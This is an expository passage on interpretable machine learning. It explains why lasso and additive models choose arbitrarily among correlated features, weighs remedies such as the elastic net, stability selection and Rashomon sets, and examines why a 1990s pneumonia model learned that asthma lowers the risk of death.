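These percentages don't measure how often the lasso fails in practice, because real datasets aren't random matrices and some orderly patterns of correlation satisfy the condition for any number of features. A bigger problem is that the condition depends on which features are relevant and on the signs of their coefficients, which is what the analyst is using the lasso to find out. Wasserman's guarantee about prediction error, from the first section, doesn't require this condition, so the lasso can predict nearly as well as the best model of its size while selecting the wrong features.

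### Ten lassos for house prices

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) give an example of this in ordinary data in *Machine Learning*, an article for economists. They predicted the logarithm of the value of 51,808 owner-occupied homes in the 2011 American Housing Survey from 150 variables, such as floor area and number of rooms. When they trained on 10,000 homes and tested on the rest, the lasso explained 43.3 per cent of the variance and ordinary least squares explained 41.7 per cent.

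Then they randomly split the whole dataset into ten groups of about 5,000 homes and fitted a separate lasso to each, using the same penalty so that it could not explain any differences. Each model left out more than half of the variables. A variable that one model used was often missing from another, and few variables followed a stable pattern. The share of variance explained stayed roughly constant across the models.

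All ten groups came from the same population, so the differences are not evidence about housing markets. Mullainathan and Spiess attribute them to correlation among the variables. The number of rooms and the floor area can substitute for each other in predicting price, and when many sets of variables predict about equally well, the choice between them "can effectively come down to the flip of a coin". They conclude that the irrepresentable condition is probably not realistic for these data.

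When two features overlap, least squares at least gives large standard errors, which the reader can take as a warning. A lasso normally gives one feature a nonzero coefficient and the other exactly zero, and its output doesn't show how close it came to choosing the other feature.

### Seventy genes, and seventy others

Cancer researchers ran into the same problem on a larger scale. A gene signature is a list of genes whose combined activity in a tumour predicts how the patient will do. By the early 2000s several teams had published signatures for breast cancer that barely overlapped. One team's list of 456 genes and another's list of 231 shared only 17.

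Different patients and laboratory methods could have explained this. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled out those explanations by using a single dataset and a single method. The data covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. They came from van 't Veer and colleagues, whose well-known 2002 signature uses 70 genes to predict whether a tumour will spread within five years. The method, which was not the lasso, ranked genes by their correlation with the outcome in a training group of 77 patients and took the top 70.

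Ein-Dor and colleagues built classifiers from genes lower down the ranking, 70 at a time. Seven of these predicted as well as the top 70, including one built from the genes ranked 701 to 770. The test group had only 19 patients, so they repeated this with 1,000 different splits of the patients into training and test groups. In more than 70 per cent of the splits, at least one classifier built from lower-ranked genes made no more errors than the one built from the top 70.

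The top 70 also depended on which patients were in the training group. Two training groups of 77 drawn from the same 96 people must share at least 58 patients, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the team drew patients with replacement, to imitate independent samples more closely, the overlap fell to 12.2. The reason is much the same as in the two-feature example. More than 1,200 genes were related to the outcome, their correlations were close together, and chance moved each correlation by about 0.1. Several genes with established roles in cancer missed the top 70, including NRAS, which ranked 260th.

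Even with large samples, the selected genes can vary widely. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 breast cancer samples and found that signatures developed from 600 samples each shared only about 17 per cent of their genes on average. The predictions were far more stable, with up to 95 per cent agreement between signatures from 300 samples, though that figure may be high because all the data came from the same type of gene chip. According to *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability*, Reyal and colleagues compared nine signatures of similar accuracy and found that they agreed on the prediction for fewer than half of the patients.

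A gene list can be associated with breast cancer survival even when its genes are chosen at random. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes, in 295 patients. Twenty-eight of the 47 did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. A signature of the effects of laughter after a meal was also significantly associated with survival, as were more than 90 per cent of random sets with over 100 genes.

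Venet and colleagues trace this to cell proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and 58 per cent of the genes they measured were correlated with an index of proliferation, so almost any large set of genes will reflect it. After they adjusted the data for the index, nearly all the association with survival disappeared for both published and random signatures.

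*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that Venet and colleagues counted a signature as predictive whether high activity went with better or worse survival, while a biological hypothesis predicts one direction. It adds that they tested the laughter signature and two other unrelated ones on only one group of patients, and that the effects were fairly weak. These are fair criticisms of the three unrelated signatures, but they weaken the main comparison less, because Venet and colleagues repeated it on a second group of patients, where an even smaller share of the published signatures beat the random sets.

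The result doesn't hold for every cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that of more than 5 million random signatures, only 1,138 predicted outcome in each of three groups of patients, and none of those did so in a fourth. Predicting outcome in several groups is harder than in one, but the contrast suggests that breast cancer is unusual in how many genes reflect one dominant process.

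### What a missing feature means

The lasso dropped age from the prostate formula in the first section because, once the three selected features were in the model, the remaining covariance between age and the errors was too small to overcome the penalty. This can happen when a feature is unrelated to the outcome, when it is only weakly related, or when it is strongly related but another feature in the model already accounts for that relationship, as with $x_2$ and its correlation of 0.49. The coefficient is zero in all three cases, so it doesn't show that age is unrelated to antigen levels.

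A feature's absence from a sparse model does not show that the feature is irrelevant. In an example from Mullainathan and Spiess, a lasso predicting house prices left out the number of dining rooms, but dining rooms may still matter to prices, even given the other variables. They also mention the temptation to read the weight on race in a wage model as a measure of discrimination. A weight of zero would be just as hard to interpret, because if neighbourhood and schooling together carry most of the information about race, the lasso may drop race even though employers discriminate.

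A missing feature also affects how to interpret the ones that remain. If the lasso selects $x_1$ in the two-feature example and an analyst refits the model with $x_1$ alone to undo the shrinkage, the coefficient of $x_1$ is 0.50 instead of 0.35, and $x_2$ doesn't appear in the formula.

The lasso's selection does support a claim about prediction. If a lasso with twenty variables predicts the prices of new homes as well as a model with all 150, then those twenty are enough for homes like these, and nobody needs to collect the other 130. This is often what a bank or a hospital wants to know, and it holds even if a different twenty would have done equally well. But it depends on the features continuing to overlap in the same way. A model that uses the number of rooms in place of floor area will work in most suburbs, but it will undervalue homes in a district of converted lofts, which have large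 floor areas and few rooms.

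## Do the remedies for arbitrary selection make the model readable?

Statisticians can stop the lasso from choosing arbitrarily between overlapping features by keeping all of them, merging them, or reporting many models instead of one. We can test these methods on the hospital data from the previous section. The diabetes and insulin columns are identical, each has a correlation of 0.6 with length of stay, and the lasso can put its whole weight of 0.5 on either one.

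### The elastic net shares the weight

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, adds the ridge penalty on squared weights to the lasso penalty. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{mean squared error}) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |b_j| + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2} \sum_j b_j^2$$

and then multiplies the weights by $1+\lambda_2$ to undo some of the shrinkage. The absolute values still push some weights to exactly zero. The squares make an even split cheaper than a lopsided one, so identical features always get identical weights. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, diabetes and insulin each get 0.30, whichever column comes first.

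For features that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie prove a limit on how far apart the weights can be. If two weights have the same sign, and the outcome is on the same scale as the features, then before the final multiplication

$$|b_i - b_j| \le \frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features. The limit falls to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1, but it is loose for less extreme correlations. At $\rho = 0.95$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ it allows a gap of 0.63. The actual gap is usually much smaller. In the previous section's example, where two such features had correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the outcome, the lasso gave weights of 0.15 and 0. The elastic net with the same $\lambda_1$ gives 0.10 and 0.08. Swapping the two correlations swaps these weights too, but that changes each of them by only about 0.03.

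The elastic net produces a longer formula than the lasso. Zou and Hastie simulated data with 40 features, of which 15 were relevant and came in three groups of five near-copies. The lasso typically kept 11 features. The elastic net typically kept 16 and had about a quarter less prediction error. In a leukaemia study, the elastic net selected 45 genes using data from 38 patients and then classified all 34 test patients correctly. The lasso can't select more features than there are cases, so it could have selected at most 38 genes.

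The even split comes from the penalty, not the data, and it makes the size of a weight depend on how many columns record the same thing. If the hospital had ten identical columns for diabetes instead of two, the penalties above would give each a weight of about 0.07. A feature unrelated to diabetes, with a correlation of only 0.2 with length of stay, would get 0.10, so a reader who ranked features by weight would put it above all ten diabetes columns.

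A strong ridge penalty also changes what the weights describe, as it did in the earlier two-feature example. When Zou and Hastie returned to the prostate data, cross-validation chose $\lambda_2 = 1000$. At that strength, each weight depends almost entirely on its feature's own correlation with the outcome and hardly at all on the other features. The test error was 24 per cent lower than the lasso's, though the test set had only 30 men.

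### Groups and averages

An analyst who knows which features overlap can tell the algorithm. The group lasso replaces the penalty on single weights with a penalty on each group $g$ of $p_g$ features:

$$\lambda \sum_g \sqrt{p_g}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j \in g} b_j^2}$$

In the group lasso, a group's weights are either all zero or, in general, all nonzero. If diabetes and insulin form a group, the penalty is $0.5\lambda$ for weights of 0.25 each and about $0.71\lambda$ for a weight of 0.5 on one column alone, so the group lasso splits the weight evenly. The method suits features that belong together by definition, such as the yes-or-no columns that record a patient's blood type. But if one useful feature shares a group with four useless ones, all five enter the formula.

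A more drastic option is to replace each cluster of overlapping features with a single representative before fitting the lasso. The representative can be the member most correlated with the outcome, or an average of all the members. Averaging helps when the features are noisy measurements of the same thing. Suppose each of five proxies equals an unmeasured signal with variance 1 plus independent noise with variance 0.25. One proxy explains 80 per cent of the signal's variance, and the average of the five explains 95 per cent. Faletto and Bien (2022) prove in *Cluster Stability Selection* that if some proxies are noisier than others, the best average weights each one in inverse proportion to its noise variance.

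An average of five blood pressure readings is easy to understand, but an average of thirty genes grouped by a clustering algorithm may be no clearer than a principal component, and it requires just as many measurements. Choosing one gene to represent the group avoids this, but the formula then doesn't show that the other 29 could have taken its place.

### Stability selection and the split vote

Another approach is to keep the lasso but trust only the features it selects repeatedly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw about 100 random subsamples, each with half the cases, and run the lasso on every one. A feature's selection probability is the share of subsamples in which it gets a nonzero weight. The analyst keeps the features whose probability reaches a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

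The method comes with a limit on mistakes. Let $p$ be the number of candidate features and $q$ the average number that the lasso selects in a subsample. Then

$$\text{expected number of false selections} \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

where a false selection is a feature whose true coefficient is zero. With 1,000 candidates, a threshold of 0.9 and 28 features per subsample, the expected number is at most about 1. The proof assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all the irrelevant features are statistically interchangeable. The second assumption is doubtful when some irrelevant features are much more correlated with relevant ones than others are. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore tested the limit on the features of two real genetic datasets, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the right answer. The number of false selections stayed close to the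 intended level, and the method found nearly as many relevant features as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

They also proposed the randomised lasso, which draws a new random penalty for each feature in every run. This helps with the problem Zhao and Yu described, where an irrelevant feature $x_3$ enters the model because it resembles a combination of two relevant ones. In their example, $x_3$ stays out only if its penalty exceeds two thirds of the sum of the other two penalties, which never happens when all three are equal. Suppose instead that each penalty is either $\lambda$ or $2.5\lambda$, with equal probability. Then $x_3$ stays out in three of the eight possible combinations. With plenty of data and a small $\lambda$, the selection probability is about 63 per cent for $x_3$ and nearly 100 per cent for the two relevant features, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the relevant features and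 excludes $x_3$.

But the method can drop both of two near-duplicate features. If the lasso picks diabetes in half of the subsamples and insulin in the other half, neither reaches a threshold of 0.6, and the final model leaves out the disease entirely. The limit on false selections still holds, because leaving out a useful feature isn't a false selection. A later version of the method, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), also limits the number of important features it misses. However, it counts a feature as important only if the lasso selects it with high probability, and the lasso selects diabetes and insulin only half the time each.

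Faletto and Bien proved that this can happen even with unlimited data. In their setup, the outcome depends on an unmeasured signal $Z$ and, slightly less strongly, on a measured feature $x_3$. The analyst has two very accurate proxies for $Z$. As the sample grows, the lasso first selects one of the proxies, each with a probability approaching one half, and then selects $x_3$. Stability selection therefore ranks $x_3$ above both proxies, although either proxy alone predicts the outcome better. The proof covers only a narrow range of signal strengths, but a simulation with ten proxies and 200 cases gave the same result. Stability selection tended to leave out all ten proxies, and for most model sizes it predicted worse than the plain lasso.

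Cluster stability selection counts a vote for a cluster whenever the lasso selects any of its members. If diabetes gets 52 votes out of 100 and insulin gets the other 48, the cluster gets 100. The analyst then represents the cluster in the formula by a simple average of its members, an average weighted by votes, or the member with the most votes.

Faletto and Bien tested all three on 1,058 samples of a small flowering plant, predicting flowering time from 1,000 genetic markers. The vote-weighted average predicted best, and the two averages gave more stable selections than the single winner at most model sizes. Naming one marker per cluster made the formula easier to read, but its predictions were somewhat less accurate and its selections somewhat less stable. The clusters also depend on the analyst's choice of cutoff, which here was a correlation of 0.5.

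### Reporting many good models

If many formulas predict equally well, why report only one? The statistician Leo Breiman wrote about this situation in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn it into a measurement. They define a Rashomon set as all the models of some chosen type whose average error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model. For each model $f$ in the set, they calculate how much it relies on a feature:

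$$\text{model reliance} = \frac{\text{error of } f \text{ after scrambling the feature}}{\text{error of } f}$$

Scrambling means giving each case the feature's value from another case chosen at random. A reliance of 1 means scrambling the feature doesn't change the model's error, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among the models in the set.

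In the hospital example, any two weights that add up to 0.6 give the smallest possible squared error, 0.64:

| Weight on diabetes | Weight on insulin | Error | Error after scrambling diabetes | Reliance on diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 2.13 |
| 1.5 | −0.9 | 0.64 | 5.14 | 8.03 |

These four models make identical predictions for every patient in the records, yet the importance of diabetes varies across them from useless to essential. The range also depends on which models the analyst allows. It runs from 1 to 2.13 if the analyst forbids negative weights, and it has no upper limit without any restriction.

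According to Fisher and colleagues, if the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, so the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom of the range is high, every good model needs the feature. A wide range, like the one for diabetes, means that something else can replace the feature. The measure also works for sets of features. If we scramble diabetes and insulin together, the reliance is 2.13 for every model in the table, so the pair is essential even though neither column is essential alone.

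Fisher and colleagues used this method to study COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use. They fitted flexible models to the published scores and concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the main factors. The conclusion assumes that at least one of their good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Nobody outside the company can check that assumption.

A separate range for each feature does not show how the features replace one another. When negative weights are forbidden, reliance on diabetes and reliance on insulin each range from 1 to 2.13, which might suggest that a good model could ignore both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) instead records each good model's reliance on all the features at once. On a plot of these values, models that rely less on diabetes rely more on insulin. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that importance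 measures over sets of good models can also change when the data change slightly.

A reader can learn more about the data from these methods than from a single lasso, but a doctor can't apply a range to a patient. Somebody still has to choose one formula, and its coefficients will be as arbitrary as before.

### Correlated curves in additive models

Overlap also affects models that use curves instead of straight lines. A generalised additive model replaces each term $b_jx_j$ with a function $f_j(x_j)$ and adds up the results, so a reader can look at one graph per feature. Many researchers treat these models as the best compromise between accuracy and interpretability. Their equivalent of collinearity is concurvity, a strong relationship between the outputs of the curves.

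Concurvity can occur even when the features have no linear correlation. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which $x_1$ follows a bell curve around zero, $x_2 = |x_1|$, and the outcome equals $x_2$. The correlation between the features is zero, so a variance inflation factor would not reveal the problem. But for any number $a$, the curves $f_1(x_1) = a|x_1|$ and $f_2(x_2) = (1-a)x_2$ add up to a perfect prediction, so the graph for $x_1$ can be flat, V-shaped or an upside-down V.

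Similar disagreements occur with real data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms for fitting additive models on ten datasets. The four best algorithms had almost the same average accuracy, but the graphs they produced could differ a lot. On criminal records from Broward County, one model showed almost no effect of race on the risk of rearrest, while two others of similar accuracy showed a clear effect.

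The model without a race effect was a sparse version of a common tree-based algorithm. The standard version adjusts the curve of every feature in turn, while the sparse version always adjusts the curve that reduces the error most. A feature with a modest effect therefore gets little or no adjustment if stronger features carry the same information. The flat graph for race doesn't show that race is unrelated to rearrest in these data, and neither would a zero weight in a lasso.

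Chang and colleagues also found that the sparse version often did worse on small groups. On the Broward data, its prediction loss was 0.5 per cent higher than the standard version's overall and 6.5 per cent higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and for the 11 Native Americans the loss was 2.3 per cent lower. Census data on income provide better evidence. The sparse version's loss there was 5.3 per cent higher overall, 7.1 per cent higher for 311 American Indians and Eskimos, and 19 per cent higher for 271 people in the category "other". A feature that matters mainly for a small group adds little to average accuracy, so an algorithm that selects features for the largest overall gain tends to leave it out.

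Siems and colleagues penalise concurvity directly. They add a penalty to the prediction error, proportional to the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves. They fitted the model to California house prices from 60 random starting points with the penalty and 60 without it. Without the penalty, the curves for the number of households and for population largely cancelled each other out, and the importance of correlated features varied a lot between runs. With the penalty, both curves were nearly flat, and importance was generally more consistent. The prediction error rose by about 10 per cent.

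However, for strongly correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, the results fell into two clusters, because the penalty encourages the model to use one feature and drop the other. When two features were identical, the random starting point determined which one the model kept. The penalty removed the cancelling curves but made the choice between features arbitrary again, as it is with the lasso.

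### What a remedy has to give up

When two columns are identical, every method has a drawback. The hospital's data provide no basis for dividing the credit between diabetes and insulin, so an analyst who doesn't want to pick one arbitrarily has three options. Keeping both makes the formula longer. Merging them creates a term that no longer refers to a single feature. Reporting every good model leaves several formulas instead of one.

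I think merging is usually the best choice when the cluster has an obvious name, such as "diabetes or insulin", because it gives a short formula that the data support. But a researcher who wants to know whether the disease or the drug is associated with longer stays needs records of other patients, such as people who treat their diabetes with tablets, and this hospital has none.

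## Why did a pneumonia model learn that asthma lowers the risk of death?

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They wanted to let doctors treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. One model contained a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The rule fitted the records, but the records contained no patients treated at home, a gap like the one in the diabetes example.

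*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's ideal as a model that uses only a few findings and that a physician could work out on paper. The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 per cent of them died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the same patients to compare eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, if-then rules and a neural network.

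Both papers list asthma among the inputs, but neither includes the asthma rule. The published account of it came two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Caruana had worked on the neural networks in the original project. According to this account, asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that rates them as low risk would suggest sending them home without that treatment.

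The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. If the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had almost certainly found it too. The team could have fixed that problem by retraining a network without asthmatics, removing the asthma column, or relabelling the asthmatics as deaths. They worried more that a network might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see that weight and change it.

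### How much accuracy did the choice cost?

Caruana and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.86 for the neural networks and 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the project's datasets. That looks like a lot of predictive performance to give up for readability. The figures come from a second group of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. This study predicted "dire outcomes": death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. Fewer than half of the dire outcomes in the test group involved a death.

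The logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 cases, but 0.829 when trained on only 800. More data should not make a model this much worse, and the paper suggests that the regression's method of selecting variables may be the cause. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the best network's 0.863. So most of the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 comes from one poor regression. On the original 14,199 patients, the networks outscored logistic regression by only about 0.02.

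### The additive model

Caruana and colleagues went back to the original patients with a newer version of the generalised additive model, which adds a few terms for pairs of features to the usual curves:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, and a reader can look at each pairwise term $f_{jk}$ as a heat map. The data had 46 features, and 1,542 of the 14,199 patients (10.86 per cent) had died. The final model had 56 terms, one for each feature and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. These are the results on 4,352 test patients:

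| Model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read, so the readable models were also the most accurate on these data. Part of their lead over logistic regression came from how they handled measurements such as age. The regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen, and the additive model with pairs lost about 0.01 when it used the same ranges.

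The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get care earlier and more aggressively. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease as another example. He notes that the 1990s rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so reading its rules had exposed only one of several problems.

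The chest pain feature may have a simpler explanation. The 1997 study's list of the 46 variables has no "history of chest pain", but it has "pleuritic chest pain" in the same place. Pleuritic chest pain is a sharp pain on breathing and a common symptom of pneumonia itself. If the two names refer to the same column, the feature may be weak evidence of whether patients had a heart condition or were already seeing a doctor. Readers can't tell from the graph which name is right, but they need to know to explain it.

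### When a zero means that nobody wrote anything down

Some features record what the hospital staff did as well as the patient's condition. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91 per cent of the patients, because the company that compiled the database entered a zero whenever the value was normal or missing from the medical record. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult.

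A linear term for heart rate would treat patients whose rate is recorded as zero as having the slowest hearts. The additive model can give zero its own score, but it has no data on a rate of 80. If a hospital connected the model to a monitor that reported actual heart rates, most patients would have values that never occurred in training. Caruana and colleagues found the problem because the graph looked odd, so drawing graphs can help reveal such errors.

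Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, is coded the same way. The model gives a lower risk to patients with a zero, and Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. However, a normal result also counts as zero, so the lower risk may partly come from healthy kidneys. If the hospital began testing everyone, the part that comes from doctors' judgement would disappear, because they would no longer skip the test for patients who looked well. The model's coefficient or curve for the test would then be out of date, even though neither pneumonia nor the patients had changed.

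### Who supplied the reason?

The case is a strong argument for models with readable parts, because people saw the asthma rule, doubted it and stopped it from reaching patients. It is a weaker argument for short models. The rule-based models in Cooper and colleagues' 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules, far too many for anyone to work through a prediction by hand. In Lipton's terms, they were decomposable but not simulatable, and being able to read individual rules was enough to catch the error. A sparser model might even have hidden it. If a lasso had dropped asthma and kept chronic lung disease or wheezing, part of the pattern could have remained in the weights of those features and attracted less attention.

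People also noticed the problem only because they already expected asthma, a lung disease, to make pneumonia more dangerous. Few people would notice a wrong sign on the sodium level, and nobody could notice one on an anonymous component such as V14 in the card fraud data.

Caruana says that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. They said that asthmatics were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care, and that they probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. The list of 46 features includes neither the treatment a patient received nor how long the patient waited before coming in, so no reader could have found the reason in the model, however clearly it was written.

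A third possible explanation is that the data cover only people who were admitted. Suppose that, with or without asthma, half of all pneumonia cases are mild, with a death rate of 2 per cent, and half are severe, with a death rate of 20 per cent. If a hospital admits every asthmatic with pneumonia but only the severe cases among other patients, 11 per cent of its asthmatic inpatients will die, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Asthma then looks protective even though nobody got better treatment. The model's other features would remove some of this difference, but only to the extent that they measure severity.

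All three explanations would produce the same downward step in the graph, but they have different implications for sending an asthmatic home. If intensive care produced the low death rate, sending the patient home is dangerous. If asthmatics came in earlier, they would keep some of that advantage at home. If the hospital admitted asthmatics with milder cases, an asthmatic at home is at no more risk than anyone else who is equally ill.

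The age curve also has several possible explanations. Predicted risk jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat people over 85 differently. They add that the second jump may be an artefact of the model. Testing these explanations requires data beyond the curve itself.

### Risk under usual care and risk at home

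An insurer predicting how many pneumonia patients will die should use the asthma pattern as it stands, because it needs the risk of death under the treatment such patients normally get. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs the risk of death if the patient goes home. Caruana says the same model is suitable for setting premiums but not for deciding admissions.

The overall death rate among asthmatics is an average over the places where they received treatment:

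$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = p_{\text{ICU}}\, r_{\text{ICU}} + p_{\text{ward}}\, r_{\text{ward}} + p_{\text{home}}\, r_{\text{home}}$$

Each $p$ is the share of asthmatics treated in that place and each $r$ is their death rate. Suppose 70 per cent go to intensive care and 4 per cent of them die, while 30 per cent go to an ordinary ward and 9 per cent of them die. Their overall death rate is 2.8 + 2.7 = 5.5 per cent. In a database of inpatients $p_{\text{home}}$ is zero, so $r_{\text{home}}$ drops out of the equation. The records would be the same whether it was 5 per cent or 40 per cent, so neither more inpatients nor a better algorithm would help to estimate it. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the similar example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, so its data can't show what would happen without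 the aspirin.

Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. That is a reasonable medical judgement, but these data can't confirm it.

The database contains no patients who were treated at home, so the problem extends beyond asthma. The 1990s teams knew this, which is why Ambrosino and colleagues call their two classes "low risk" and "high risk". The 1997 study states the assumption behind the project, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The asthma rule matters because that assumption probably fails for patients with asthma. The study explains that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would settle the matter but would be unethical, because some severely ill people would end up at home.

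The second dataset included patients treated at home, which helped only partly. In the 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues, doctors had sent home 280 of the 686 patients in the test group, and 5 of them (1.8 per cent) had dire outcomes. The neural network would have sent home 394, of whom 5 (1.3 per cent) had dire outcomes. But 132 of those 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how they would have done at home.

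Its figures imply that 3 of those 132 had dire outcomes despite hospital care. If home treatment had doubled that number to 6, the network's rate would have been 8 out of 394, or 2.0 per cent, and its apparent advantage over the doctors would have disappeared.

### Does editing the asthma term repair the model?

Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert correct the model by either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They centre every graph on an average of zero, so deleting one doesn't shift the average score. The edit takes seconds, and nothing as simple is possible in a neural network.

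An expert who edits the asthma term must still choose a new value for it. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of death, and the fitted asthma term is −0.5. The model then predicts 6 per cent, which is the risk under usual care. Setting the term to zero gives 10 per cent, which treats asthma as irrelevant, and redrawing it as +0.5 gives 15 per cent, which is the expert's guess. None of these is an estimate of the risk at home. Test data can't settle the choice, because the test patients were in hospital too. A correct edit would probably make the model look less accurate, since it moves the predictions away from what happened to treated asthmatics.

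There is another difficulty, which comes from overlapping features. One of the 46 features is the number of diseases a patient has, from 0 to 10. According to the 1997 study it counts the ten conditions listed above it, including asthma, and each of those also has a column of its own. The count is therefore exactly the sum of ten other features, an extreme case of concurvity. We can add 0.2 to the term for each disease and subtract 0.2 per disease from the curve for the count, and every prediction stays the same. Here are two versions of such a model, with invented numbers:

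| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Term for asthma | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Term for cancer | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Curve for the number of diseases | rises 0.2 per disease | flat |
| Total for a patient with only asthma | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Same patient after setting the asthma term to zero | +0.2 | 0 |

The two versions make the same predictions for every patient until the expert edits the asthma term. In version A, setting that term to zero gives a patient whose only disease is asthma a higher predicted risk than a patient with no disease, because the count still includes asthma. In version B, the same edit gives the two patients equal risk. Which version the expert sees depends on the fitting algorithm. With slightly different numbers, even the sign of the asthma term would be arbitrary, because a term of −0.1 with a count term that rises by 0.2 gives the same predictions as a term of +0.1 with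 a flat count term. An expert has to add the two graphs to see how asthma affects the prediction, and edit both to change that effect.

Wheezing and chronic lung disease can also carry part of the pattern, though less exactly, so deleting the asthma column before training is a bad repair. Suppose asthma has a term of −0.3 and is 30 percentage points more common among patients who wheeze. Deleting the column and refitting will lower the wheezing term by very roughly 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Some of the misleading reduction in predicted risk moves to wheezing, where it is harder to recognise. In his 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana advises keeping suspicious features in the model during training and editing them afterwards, because removing them first hides the problem and makes it harder to correct.

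Caruana and colleagues write that their models rest on correlation, even though being so easy to read makes it tempting to interpret them causally. Adding or removing features and retraining would change the graphs for some of the remaining features. An edit is therefore specific to one fitted model, and if the hospital retrains with a new column, the expert has to check everything again.

The edit is still a sensible precaution. Raising the asthma term makes the model recommend admission more often, as doctors already did, and an unnecessary hospital stay is usually a smaller mistake than a death at home. But the edited model can't provide a trustworthy probability of death for an untreated asthmatic.

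### What happens after doctors start using the model?

Monitoring would probably catch the asthma error if the experts missed it. If doctors sent asthmatics home and more of them died, the deaths would be among patients with low risk scores, and the model's accuracy would fall.

The opposite error, withholding care from patients with high scores, can go unnoticed. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, warn that a model can harm patients while its predictions remain accurate. Suppose that 40 per cent of pneumonia patients over 90 die when they receive intensive care, and a model correctly gives them a high score. Doctors decide that intensive care is futile for this group and stop offering it, and 60 per cent now die. Because the high-scoring patients die more often, the model separates deaths from survivors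 better than before, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy would see an improvement. The harm would be the same if the formula had only two clearly labelled terms, because it comes from treating a risk under usual care as if it were fixed.

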